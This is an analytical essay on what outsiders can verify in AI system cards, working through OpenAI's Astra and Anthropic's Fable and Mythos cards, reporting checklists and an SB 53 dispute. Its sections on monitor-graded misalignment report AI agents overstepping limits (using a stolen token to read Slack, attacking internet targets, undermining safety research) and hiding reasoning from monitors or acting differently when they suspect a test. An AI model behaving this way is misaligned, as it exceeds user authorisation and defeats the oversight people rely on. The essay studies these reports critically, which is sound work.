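# Limits on what outside readers can verify from AI system cards

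## System cards, their outside readers, and what it means to verify a claim

A system card is a document published with a new AI model, in which the developer reports what the model can do, which safety tests the company ran, what protections surround the model, and why the company judged it fit for release. OpenAI, Anthropic and other makers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) publish them regularly. A card is usually the fullest public account of how a model did in testing, but the company that wrote it also built the model, picked the tests, ran most of them, and has a product to sell.

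An outsider can check some statements in a system card within minutes. Checking others requires access that developers grant to very few people, and a few statements depend on judgements that no test could settle. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know something about what a card is based on, what different outsiders can see, and what it means to call a claim "verified".

### From model card to system card

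The system card descends from the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained model. The problem it addressed was narrow by present standards. Commercial face-recognition software made far more errors on some groups of people than on others, and buyers had no way of knowing, so a model card would break results down by group. It had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper included example cards for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity.

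Mitchell and her co-authors wanted developers to test on datasets that third parties could also use to check the numbers. They conceded that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to rule out misleading ones, and they named outside auditing and adversarial testing as complements to cards.

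The word "system" was added because a model rarely works alone. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a pilot card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. It gave the example of an image classifier that may flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another, a difference that a card for the classifier alone would miss. OpenAI credited both model cards and system cards in the *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023, and widened the analysis to include use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It did the same for an image generator in the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. The two terms are still sometimes mixed up. Anthropic (2026) corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its document for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then four days later added a changelog entry that mentions "the Opus 4.5 model card".

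System cards have grown much longer, though unevenly. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues) gives page counts of one each for GPT-2 and GPT-3, 60 for GPT-4, 60 or 64 for GPT-5 (both figures appear) and more than 200 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude Opus 4.7 card has 232 pages, according to the blogger plzai's *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, but OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 has five.

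System cards follow no common template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that technical categories appeared in more than 90 percent of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. It also found that leading developers emphasized very different topics. Meta gave space to the environmental footprint of Llama 4, xAI concentrated on how Grok 4.1 refuses requests and resists attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety testing. A reader trying to compare one company's claims with another's will often find that the other company's card doesn't cover the same topic.

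### What a card describes

A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can freely run, alter and inspect the model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, so customers send text to the companies' servers and receive text back.

Developers save many versions of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, and the version a company tests may not be the one it sells. OpenAI analysed two versions of GPT-4, an early one with minimal safety measures and the one it launched, and often described the risks of the early one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI also warns in the card that its comparison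 figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first launched.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to keep a model from causing harm, and they can differ while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable, the configuration for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so the claim "the model refuses such requests" could be true of Fable but false of Mythos. OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests with the production safeguards switched off to see how the model itself behaves, whereas customers use the model with those safeguards on.

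The last piece is the risk threshold. Developers publish policies that define levels of dangerous capability and the protections required at each level. OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a system card, the company declares which level it places the model at. OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

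Anthropic often supports its conclusions about a model's risk by comparing it with another model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reasons that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people it serves). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise bases its overall conclusion on a comparison with the company's most capable model. To check such a conclusion, a reader must also check the assessment of the other model.

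### Who is looking, and from where

Here, an outside reader is anyone who judges a system card without being employed by the developer or under contract to it. Some outside readers have only the text, and others also use the product. Evaluators and auditors see more, usually under an agreement, and what a regulator can see depends on the law.

| Position | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
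| Reader of the text | The card, earlier cards, the developer's published policies | How the model behaves; any test records |
| Customer | All of that, and the released model's answers with safeguards on | The weights, unreleased snapshots, the model without safeguards |
| Contracted evaluator | What the agreement grants, often a snapshot before release | The developer's internal tests and data |
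| Auditor | Non-public records and practices that bear on a stated standard | Whatever lies outside the scope of the audit |
| Regulator | What the law entitles it to demand | What the law does not reach |

These people also want different things. A 2020 report on verifiable claims, which OpenAI wrote with outside co-authors, framed their needs as questions. A user wants to know whether a promised level of privacy is real. A regulator wants to trace the steps that led to an accident and needs a standard for judging a company's safety claims. An academic lacks the computing power to test large systems, and a rival developer wants assurance that its competitors are not cutting corners. The report proposed ten remedies, from third-party auditing to secure hardware.

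The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a government, but it did not act as a regulator in the release of Astra. It tested the model, and OpenAI summarised the findings in the card and decided on the release.

### Five things "verified" can mean

When someone writes that a claim in a system card "has been verified", the phrase may carry any of five meanings:

1. The claim is in the card: the developer made it, publicly, on a known date.
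2. The card is consistent: the claim agrees with the rest of the document and with the developer's other publications.
3. The result is reproducible: someone independent ran the same test and got the same result.
4. The test is valid: it measures what the claim is about.
5. The release decision follows from the evidence.

Confirming that a claim appears in the card has some value, because critics can quote the published sentence back at the company that wrote it. They should note the date of their copy, because developers revise cards after release, as OpenAI did several times with Astra's.

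To check consistency, a reader needs only the documents and time to compare them. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi compared Anthropic's card with its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that the company had described the same change to its biological and chemical threshold as a "clarification" in the card and a revision in the policy. He thought the change made the threshold harder to reach, so the choice of word mattered.

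Reproducing a result makes it independent of the developer but doesn't establish what it means, which is a question of validity. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a test score. The brief separates criteria, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from constructs, which can't, such as intelligence. A high arithmetic score supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator but gives little support to the claim that it is intelligent. The brief's real-world example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that companies cite as proof of general reasoning ability. System cards are largely meant to inform readers about constructs, such as whether a model is "aligned", "robust" or "safe".

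The release decision is the hardest part of a system card to verify. A reader would have to know the threshold the developer applied and all the relevant evidence, including any against release, and also agree with the developer on how much risk is tolerable.

These five are not successive steps, because a test can be perfectly reproducible and still measure the wrong thing, and a reader can sometimes see from a test's description that it is invalid, without running it. Refuting a claim also tends to take less work than confirming it. A single contradiction shows that a card is inconsistent, but showing that a 232-page document is consistent requires going through all of it.

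A question is "conclusively" settled here when a competent reader who trusts neither the developer nor the critic would have to accept the answer. Anyone with a dated copy of the card can settle in this way whether it contains a claim, and both sides can look up a contradiction between two published passages. To settle whether a result reproduces, the distrustful reader must be able to rerun the test or have reason to trust whoever did. Settling whether a test is valid takes an argument that survives informed objection, which is far easier to supply for a criterion than for a construct. On the release decision, the reader might have to accept that the evidence meets the developer's stated threshold, but no evidence could force them to accept that the developer set the threshold in the right place.

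### Finding the claims in the GPT-5 card

Readers have to find the claims in a system card before they can verify them, which takes real work when the card is long. In 2026, Khuu and colleagues identified the claims in the August 2025 GPT-5 card using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The model separates a claim from the grounds offered for it and from the warrant, the assumption that justifies moving from the grounds to the claim. For example, a developer might write that a model is safe to release because it did badly on a virology test. The score is the grounds, and the warrant, which usually goes unwritten, is that a model with such a score could not help anyone make a weapon.

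Two annotators, one versed in AI safety practice and one in machine learning, marked every statement about what the model could or could not do, or about a threat that OpenAI had mitigated. A third expert, in safety-critical systems, reviewed the results with them in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. They ended with 74 claims. They then worked backwards from each claim to the requirement it would help to satisfy, which gave 22 implicit requirements. The researchers worded these requirements themselves (for example, "GPT-5 shall be fair").

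Twenty-nine of the 74 claims concern one requirement, that GPT-5 have little or no chemical or biological capability. Fairness and support for multiple languages have one claim each. OpenAI reported scores on a bias benchmark called BBQ without defining what it meant by fairness. For the requirement on emotional dependence on the chatbot, the researchers found a stated intention to do further research but no evidence that OpenAI had achieved anything.

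The researchers also drew a diagram of the argument behind the chemical and biological requirement, with evidence at the bottom, strategies above it and the conclusion on top. OpenAI treats the two fields under one heading, but the biological side of the diagram had three lines of argument of its own besides safeguards, while the chemical side had only one threshold assessment besides them. Half of all the evidence for the requirement concerned safeguards, and the warrant linking that evidence to the requirement looks weak. A working filter on a model's answers keeps users away from a dangerous capability but isn't evidence that the capability is absent. Some of that mismatch may come from how the researchers phrased the requirement, since OpenAI could reply that it only promised to contain the capability.

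The study's counts measure how much attention each subject received, not how strong the evidence is, and one good test can outweigh a dozen weak ones. The researchers settled their differences by consensus and give no rate of agreement, so another team might well count 60 claims, or 90. They studied only one card closely, though they say the findings fit their earlier look at cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Still, the gap between 29 and one is too wide for labelling differences to explain. Three specialists spent weeks on a card of some 60 pages just to list the claims to be verified.

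### One claim from the Astra card, checked five ways

In the opening summary of the Astra card, OpenAI states that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for users. Misaligned behaviour here mostly means doing things the user had not authorised or misreporting what was done.

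A reader can confirm in a minute that the claim is in the card. It appears in the safety overview, in support of the statement that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol.

A reader can check the claim for consistency against the alignment section, where OpenAI explains the method. The company took its own employees' past Codex sessions and had both models, Astra and Sol, rewrite the final turn of each conversation. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, and it could run code in a reconstructed workspace to inform them. An automated monitor then graded each turn for severity from 0 to 4. Over 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher and Sol received 73. That is 53 percent fewer for Astra, so "roughly half" is fair. If the flags are treated as independent events, a 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 30 to 69 percent, which makes chance a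 poor explanation for the gap. Flags at severity 1 or 2 also fell, from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks. Flags for searching out credentials rose, which OpenAI left out of the summary.

OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated runs. The figure for the original traffic, which several models had generated, was 0.76 percent. A few pages later, OpenAI reports that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in production and in simulation, and counts this in favour of the method. These findings don't contradict each other, because the measures differ and the original traffic came from several models, but a reader cannot reconcile them from the text.

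Reproduction is out of reach for anyone outside the company. To rerun the comparison a person would need:

- the 54,218 tasks, with their conversations and workspaces, which come from OpenAI's internal engineering;
- the exact snapshots of Astra and Sol, and the system prompt (the standing instructions) that each received, since OpenAI gave each model its own;
- the tool simulator;
- the monitor, with its instructions and its full definition of a flag at each severity.

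A customer could test Astra and Sol on a different set of coding tasks, but that would be a new experiment, and a different result would not disprove OpenAI's figure. Mitchell and her co-authors wanted evaluation data that third parties could use. The data behind OpenAI's figure are a company's private working records, and there are obvious reasons not to publish them.

Validity is where most of the doubt lies. The claim is about behaviour, and the number counts flags. OpenAI defines severity 3 as misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Whether a given turn fits that description is for the monitor to decide, and OpenAI states no error rate for it alongside the result. Leave false alarms aside, and call the share of truly severe cases that the monitor catches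 *d*. Then

34 / 73 = (Astra's true cases / Sol's true cases) × (*d* for Astra / *d* for Sol).

If the monitor catches the same share of severe cases in both models, Astra's true rate of severe cases is 47 percent of Sol's. If it catches Astra's severe cases only 47 percent as often as Sol's, the two models have the same true rate.

OpenAI's own findings support this concern. It says it judged misalignment from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. However, the four severity-3 examples it prints are mostly visible in what the model did. In one, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Monitors that saw only actions also did better on Astra than on Sol in OpenAI's tests. A detection shortfall large enough to erase the whole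 difference between the models therefore seems unlikely for conduct of that kind. It is more plausible for subtle deception, where most of the evidence is in the reasoning. False alarms would have the opposite effect. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 3,000, about 18 of each model's flags would be false, and the true gap would be wider than the published one. To judge the gap, a reader needs the monitor's rates of missed cases and false alarms for each model.

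A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, and in the simulation Astra showed such suspicion more than three times as often as Sol (9.6 against 2.8 percent). OpenAI dropped every task where either model had voiced suspicion and still found about 57 percent fewer severity-3 flags for Astra. This is a good check, but it misses any suspicion that a model doesn't voice. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol guess which of two sessions was real, and Sol picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time. A perfect simulation would yield 50 percent, but so would a judge that guessed at random, so the figure means little without some measure of how good a judge Sol is.

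The result is even further removed from the release decision. OpenAI describes it as an additional signal about risk inside the company and cautions against reading it as a direct measure of safety outside, where users and tasks differ. The comparison is also relative, so halving Sol's rate is reassuring only if Sol's rate was close to acceptable. In absolute terms, Astra drew about one severe flag per 1,600 tasks, or about 630 per million.

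Other evidence in the card is mixed. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, UK AISI saw Astra attack targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence either way, because its testing window was short and Astra often remarked that it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra had become harder to monitor, and wrote that it was confident in deploying the model based on its overall alignment results.

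To check that inference, a reader would need to know what rate of flags would have stopped the release, how often Astra's customers would give it tasks like these, and how OpenAI weighed UK AISI's findings against its own. Two readers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether one serious overreach in 1,600 tasks is tolerable in a product on general sale.

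## What a reader can establish from the text alone

A reader who has only the documents can compare a card's summary with its detailed results, the card with earlier cards, its reporting with a checklist, the release with the developer's own safety framework, and today's copy with an older one. For a time in 2026, outsiders could do little more than this with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a US export-control directive led the company to shut down both models for every user worldwide. Outside readers still had the card, which is more than 300 pages long, but could not test its claims on the models.

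### The summary against the detailed results

OpenAI claims in the overview of the Astra card that Astra is "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Results later in the card support the claim and let a reader work out how much of the improvement reaches customers. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions that tell the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. Without the policy, Astra produced an unintended outcome in 3.4 percent of cases and Sol in 18.8 percent, so Astra's rate was 82 percent lower. With the policy, which is the default for users, the rates were 3.0 and 8.0 percent, so Astra's was 62.5 percent lower.

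OpenAI adds that showing Astra the policy reduced the rate further. The total did fall, but leaks of private data rose from 4.3 to 4.5 percent and disruptions of service from zero to 0.3 percent. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a reader can't tell because OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs.

By comparing a developer's summary with the results under it, a reader can prove that the summary is stronger or vaguer than those results, because the developer wrote both. Sometimes the qualifying detail is in someone else's document. OpenAI launched Astra with a score of 99.9 percent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize, which built the benchmark, measured 62.7 percent with its own harness (the software that gives a model its tasks and tools). Both figures are accurate, but a reader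 of the launch headline would learn only the higher one.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined Anthropic's entire June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in this way. Its researchers, led by Michael Riegler, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They judged the documentation and did not test the models.

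Simula's most serious charge is that Anthropic presents Mythos 5 as better than the evidence shows. Simula lists three safety results that got worse. UK AISI found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains as working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour. The model also became worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in what a model reads) and at handling self-harm. Anthropic reports all three results in the card, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", in Simula's words. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the pattern industry-wide.

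The card's executive summary only partly supports Simula's charge. In it, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Claude Mythos Preview's, and omits the sevenfold increase that UK AISI reported. In the launch post, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Simula has a good case on the UK AISI result but a weak one on self-harm, because Anthropic acknowledges "some regressions" in the summary and says that changes to the instructions in its chat product largely dealt with them.

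Prompt injection is harder to judge. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, and that it achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Simula's claim of a regression and Anthropic's claim of a record can both be true, because a model that scores between two predecessors does worse than one of them.

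Simula's summary also omits the base rate for the sevenfold rise, which could be, for example, from 0.1 to 0.7 percent or from 10 to 70 percent. A reader would need to check UK AISI's results in the card before deciding how alarming the rise is.

### The card against earlier cards and competitors' cards

According to Simula, Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' models. It also discloses more about contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, which can inflate a score. But Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated data. A reader would have to compare Anthropic with both its own past and its rivals to see that its disclosure about contamination had become worse but was still better than theirs.

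Simula's other main finding is that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on configurations that customers cannot get. A reader can establish this without running anything, because the test descriptions show what a rerun would need. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that evaluators who did try to test Fable 5 kept running into its safeguards. Simula notes that results outsiders cannot reproduce are common across the industry. Its finding does not show whether the scores are correct.

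Readers can sometimes learn more from changes in wording between cards than from changes in scores. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it now assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A reader who compared only the executive summaries could miss this, since Anthropic had already used the word "low" in the summary of the June card. Without Anthropic's explanation, a reader could not have told from the new label whether the model had become more dangerous or the company had become less certain of its assessment.

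Scores are a poorer basis for comparison. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare the new results with scores from earlier cards that the new tables don't include. It has also dropped two prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", saying that recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to be useful. A reader can confirm that a test is gone and check the last published scores to see whether the reason is plausible, but can't tell from the text whether the developer ran the test again without publishing the result.

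### The card against a reporting checklist

A checklist helps readers notice missing statements, which are harder to spot than weak ones. STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria covering details such as the number of questions in a test, the exact version of the model, and how well human experts did on the same questions.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They count 23 criteria in their totals because some are alternatives (one set is for tests graded by people, another for tests graded by a model), and fewer apply to some tests. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological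 risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, so each company could have improved its reporting by copying the others. None of the reports met the other seven, even partly. No company printed a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how it would combine them to reach an overall conclusion.

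The counts matter because a missing detail can change what a result means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which shows progress but not how dangerous the model is. Reed and colleagues compared the model's scores with human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they took a harder version. Even so, a reader with the report and the benchmark papers could have reached a more worrying view of the model than the report conveys.

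OpenAI's report on o3 gives the model a score of 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI disclosed that it used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every right answer, and on that version it measured 44 percent for o3 and 35 percent for o1. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling. But SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so a careful reader at the time might have suspected that the test was too easy but could not have seen the improvement.

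Reed and colleagues took some care over their scoring. Two of them assessed most of the tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and they sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. (Simula's summary includes no response from Anthropic.) They still think reasonable people could score some items differently, so a gap between 11 criteria and 10 would mean nothing, though one between 11 and 5 is probably real.

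*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators, from 0 to 2 on nine items. The average score was 0.86. The reports did fairly well on what the testers had evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15). They did badly on the testers' access and resources (0.35) and worst on what the survey calls integrity, meaning how the testers were chosen and who paid them (0.15). Only three reports gave any information on integrity, mostly about the people hired to provide human comparison scores. Reporting also varied a good deal within a single company, with the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

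These scores measure how thoroughly evaluations are reported, and Staufer and colleagues did not judge how well they were carried out. An evaluator who admits that nobody reviewed the work, and justifies this, gets full marks for the item on review. Staufer and colleagues also concede that it is still hard to verify whether the disclosed information is accurate. A developer could therefore address every item with statements that no outsider can confirm. A low score does prove that readers lack the information to interpret the results.

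Both surveys end in the first half of 2025, and some of the gaps have since narrowed. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic states that its results come from the final model snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and it commits to marking whether each test used the configuration with or without extra safeguards. STREAM has criteria for both. Developers have also begun to report on subjects that STREAM's criteria don't cover. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) scored Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on five indicators of how openly they report on monitoring a model's written reasoning. It found that OpenAI, in the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, became the first developer to report as part of a standard release how much the chain of thought improves monitoring. Two of the paper's authors assigned the scores on a scale with only the top and bottom defined, and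 they advise treating the exact rankings as indicative.

System cards still omit some basic details. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote *Audit Cards*, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI provides "barely any details" in the Astra card about its internal test for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), not even the number of test items (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). The card readily gives such numbers elsewhere, such as the 1,810 attacks in a prompt-injection benchmark. Similar omissions occur outside developers' own documents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 213 results for GPT-5, reported by 19 organisations, and found that 202 of them lacked at least one of two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer.

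### The release against the developer's own framework

This comparison now matters under California law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The first public dispute came a month later, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

Both sides agree on how OpenAI rated the model. In the card, OpenAI says this is the first launch it is treating as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards", but that it has no definitive evidence that the model reaches the threshold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less guarded on the day of release, when Fortune (2026) quoted him calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

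The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the complaint. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

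OpenAI answered that the safeguards weren't required. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the card that it intended the extra safeguards to be needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, citing indirect (proxy) tests and the judgement of its internal experts.

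Whether the framework required the safeguards therefore depends on how one reads it and on what the model can do:

| Reading of the framework | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project: a High rating in cybersecurity is enough | Required | Required |
| OpenAI: a High rating together with long-range autonomy | Required | Not required |

OpenAI's defence works only in the bottom right-hand cell. Its reading has to be correct and the model has to lack autonomy.

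OpenAI called the text ambiguous, so it can't also say that the text plainly supports the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and saw no ambiguity. OpenAI published its clarification with the model, in the same document in which it reported following the rule. This timing supports the Midas Project's criticism that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before release. The dates don't show what the original wording required. Informed readers disagree about that, and only someone with authority to interpret the framework, such as a court, could settle it.

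The text alone establishes less about autonomy. OpenAI has acknowledged that it lacks a definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies while it develops better tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a fair reason for doubt, but a model can outperform others without reaching the level of autonomy the framework refers to. A reader can say with confidence that OpenAI has not proved its point, but neither side's documents establish whether the later model had that level of autonomy.

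The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune changed its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and anyone citing the case should be as careful, because the public record contains a complaint and a denial but no ruling. Frameworks can also change between releases, so the date of a reader's copy matters here too. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to these frameworks.

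### Today's copy against an older one

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had changed it on three dates by the end of the month, according to its change log. On 9 September it expanded the caveats in the alignment section, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a chart from it "to reduce confusion". On 22 September it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a misconfiguration, and noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. On 29 September it added an appendix about a new product built on Astra.

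The HealthBench correction shows how much a reader can check on the page and how little that may prove. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, and it publishes the rule. For HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's unadjusted score is 68.2 and its answers average 3,185 characters, which gives

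68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.7.

That is the score OpenAI reports. Astra's other three HealthBench scores and the stated differences from GPT-5.6 Sol also follow from the published rule. But the figures OpenAI withdrew could have passed the same check, since a misconfigured test also produces a score and an average length. OpenAI found the error by some other means. Its change log doesn't give the old values or describe the misconfiguration, so a reader would need a copy saved before 22 September to find out how large the error was and in which direction.

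The launch post for Astra changed faster than the card. Forlini compared snapshots of the post from an internet archive and found that Astra's hallucination rate was listed as 4.2 percent in the first five, 2 percent by 5:20 that afternoon, and 4.2 percent again by the time she wrote. The rate listed for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. For a few hours, Astra appeared to hallucinate 79 percent less than Sol, compared with 66 percent less under the original and restored figures. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83.

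OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and setup, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, two of whose models gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional. Readers can tell from the snapshots that the numbers changed and roughly when, but not why. The mixed direction of the changes is some evidence against simple manipulation.

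A revision can also make a criticism out of date. Simula objected that Anthropic had added a background measure to the June card's models that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This was true of the card as first published. On 9 June Anthropic wrote that its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models "will not be visible to the user". Two days later it changed the safeguard, and in its apps the model now passes such requests to an Opus model and notifies the user. Anthropic records this change in the changelog but doesn't mention there that the earlier version was hidden. The original sentence can still be found in a comment on the forum Hacker News, posted by a reader on the day the card came out. "Covert" was a fair description of how the original safeguard worked, though Anthropic had announced it in the card.

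Automatic trackers now help readers monitor these documents for changes. ConductAtlas (2026) records successive versions of developers' documents, each with a hash, a short code computed from the text. If any character in the text changes, so does the hash. On 5 September it logged a revision of OpenAI's GPT-5 card that changed only links to other pages. A hash can show that two copies differ, but a person still has to read them to find out whether the difference matters.

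### Unsupported and false

A reader can show from the text alone that the published evidence doesn't support a conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, because the developer may have good evidence that it didn't publish, or may have drawn a correct conclusion from bad evidence. For example, the published evidence doesn't support OpenAI's statement about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, but the statement may be true.

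In a few cases, a reader can prove a claim wrong from the text alone, such as when a developer makes an arithmetic mistake or says it reports a result that is missing. When two statements contradict each other, the reader knows that at least one is wrong but often can't tell which. Many apparent contradictions also disappear once the reader knows the test settings. For example, hallucination rates of 4.2 and 2 percent could both be accurate for the same model if OpenAI ran the test differently each time.

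A critic can sometimes object to a system card without showing that any of its claims are false. If a developer publishes a card to explain why a model is fit for release, and the reasons don't support that conclusion, the card fails to justify the release, even if the model later turns out to be harmless. This is a legitimate objection to the card and to the decision as the company explained it. A critic who goes on to say that the model is dangerous overstates the case, because that claim needs evidence from the model itself.

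A conclusion can also be well supported by the text and still mislead. Readers of the o3 report had good reason to think the model was no better at virology than its predecessor until SecureBio ran both models on the harder version of the test.

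## How the developer's choice of what to publish limits inference

A system card contains the results its developer chose to publish. Even if all of them are accurate, readers can reach a false conclusion if the developer left out results that would have changed it, a practice called selective disclosure.

Selective disclosure differs from lying, in which the developer publishes a result it knows to be false, and from error, as when OpenAI misconfigured Astra's HealthBench test and later replaced the scores. Lies and errors both put a false statement in the card that someone might catch, but selective disclosure doesn't require one. It is harder to distinguish from justified secrecy, which also keeps true results from readers. Secrecy is justified when publishing a result would do more harm than withholding it, for example by showing people how to get past a safeguard. But readers can draw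 equally wrong conclusions whatever the developer's reason for withholding a result.

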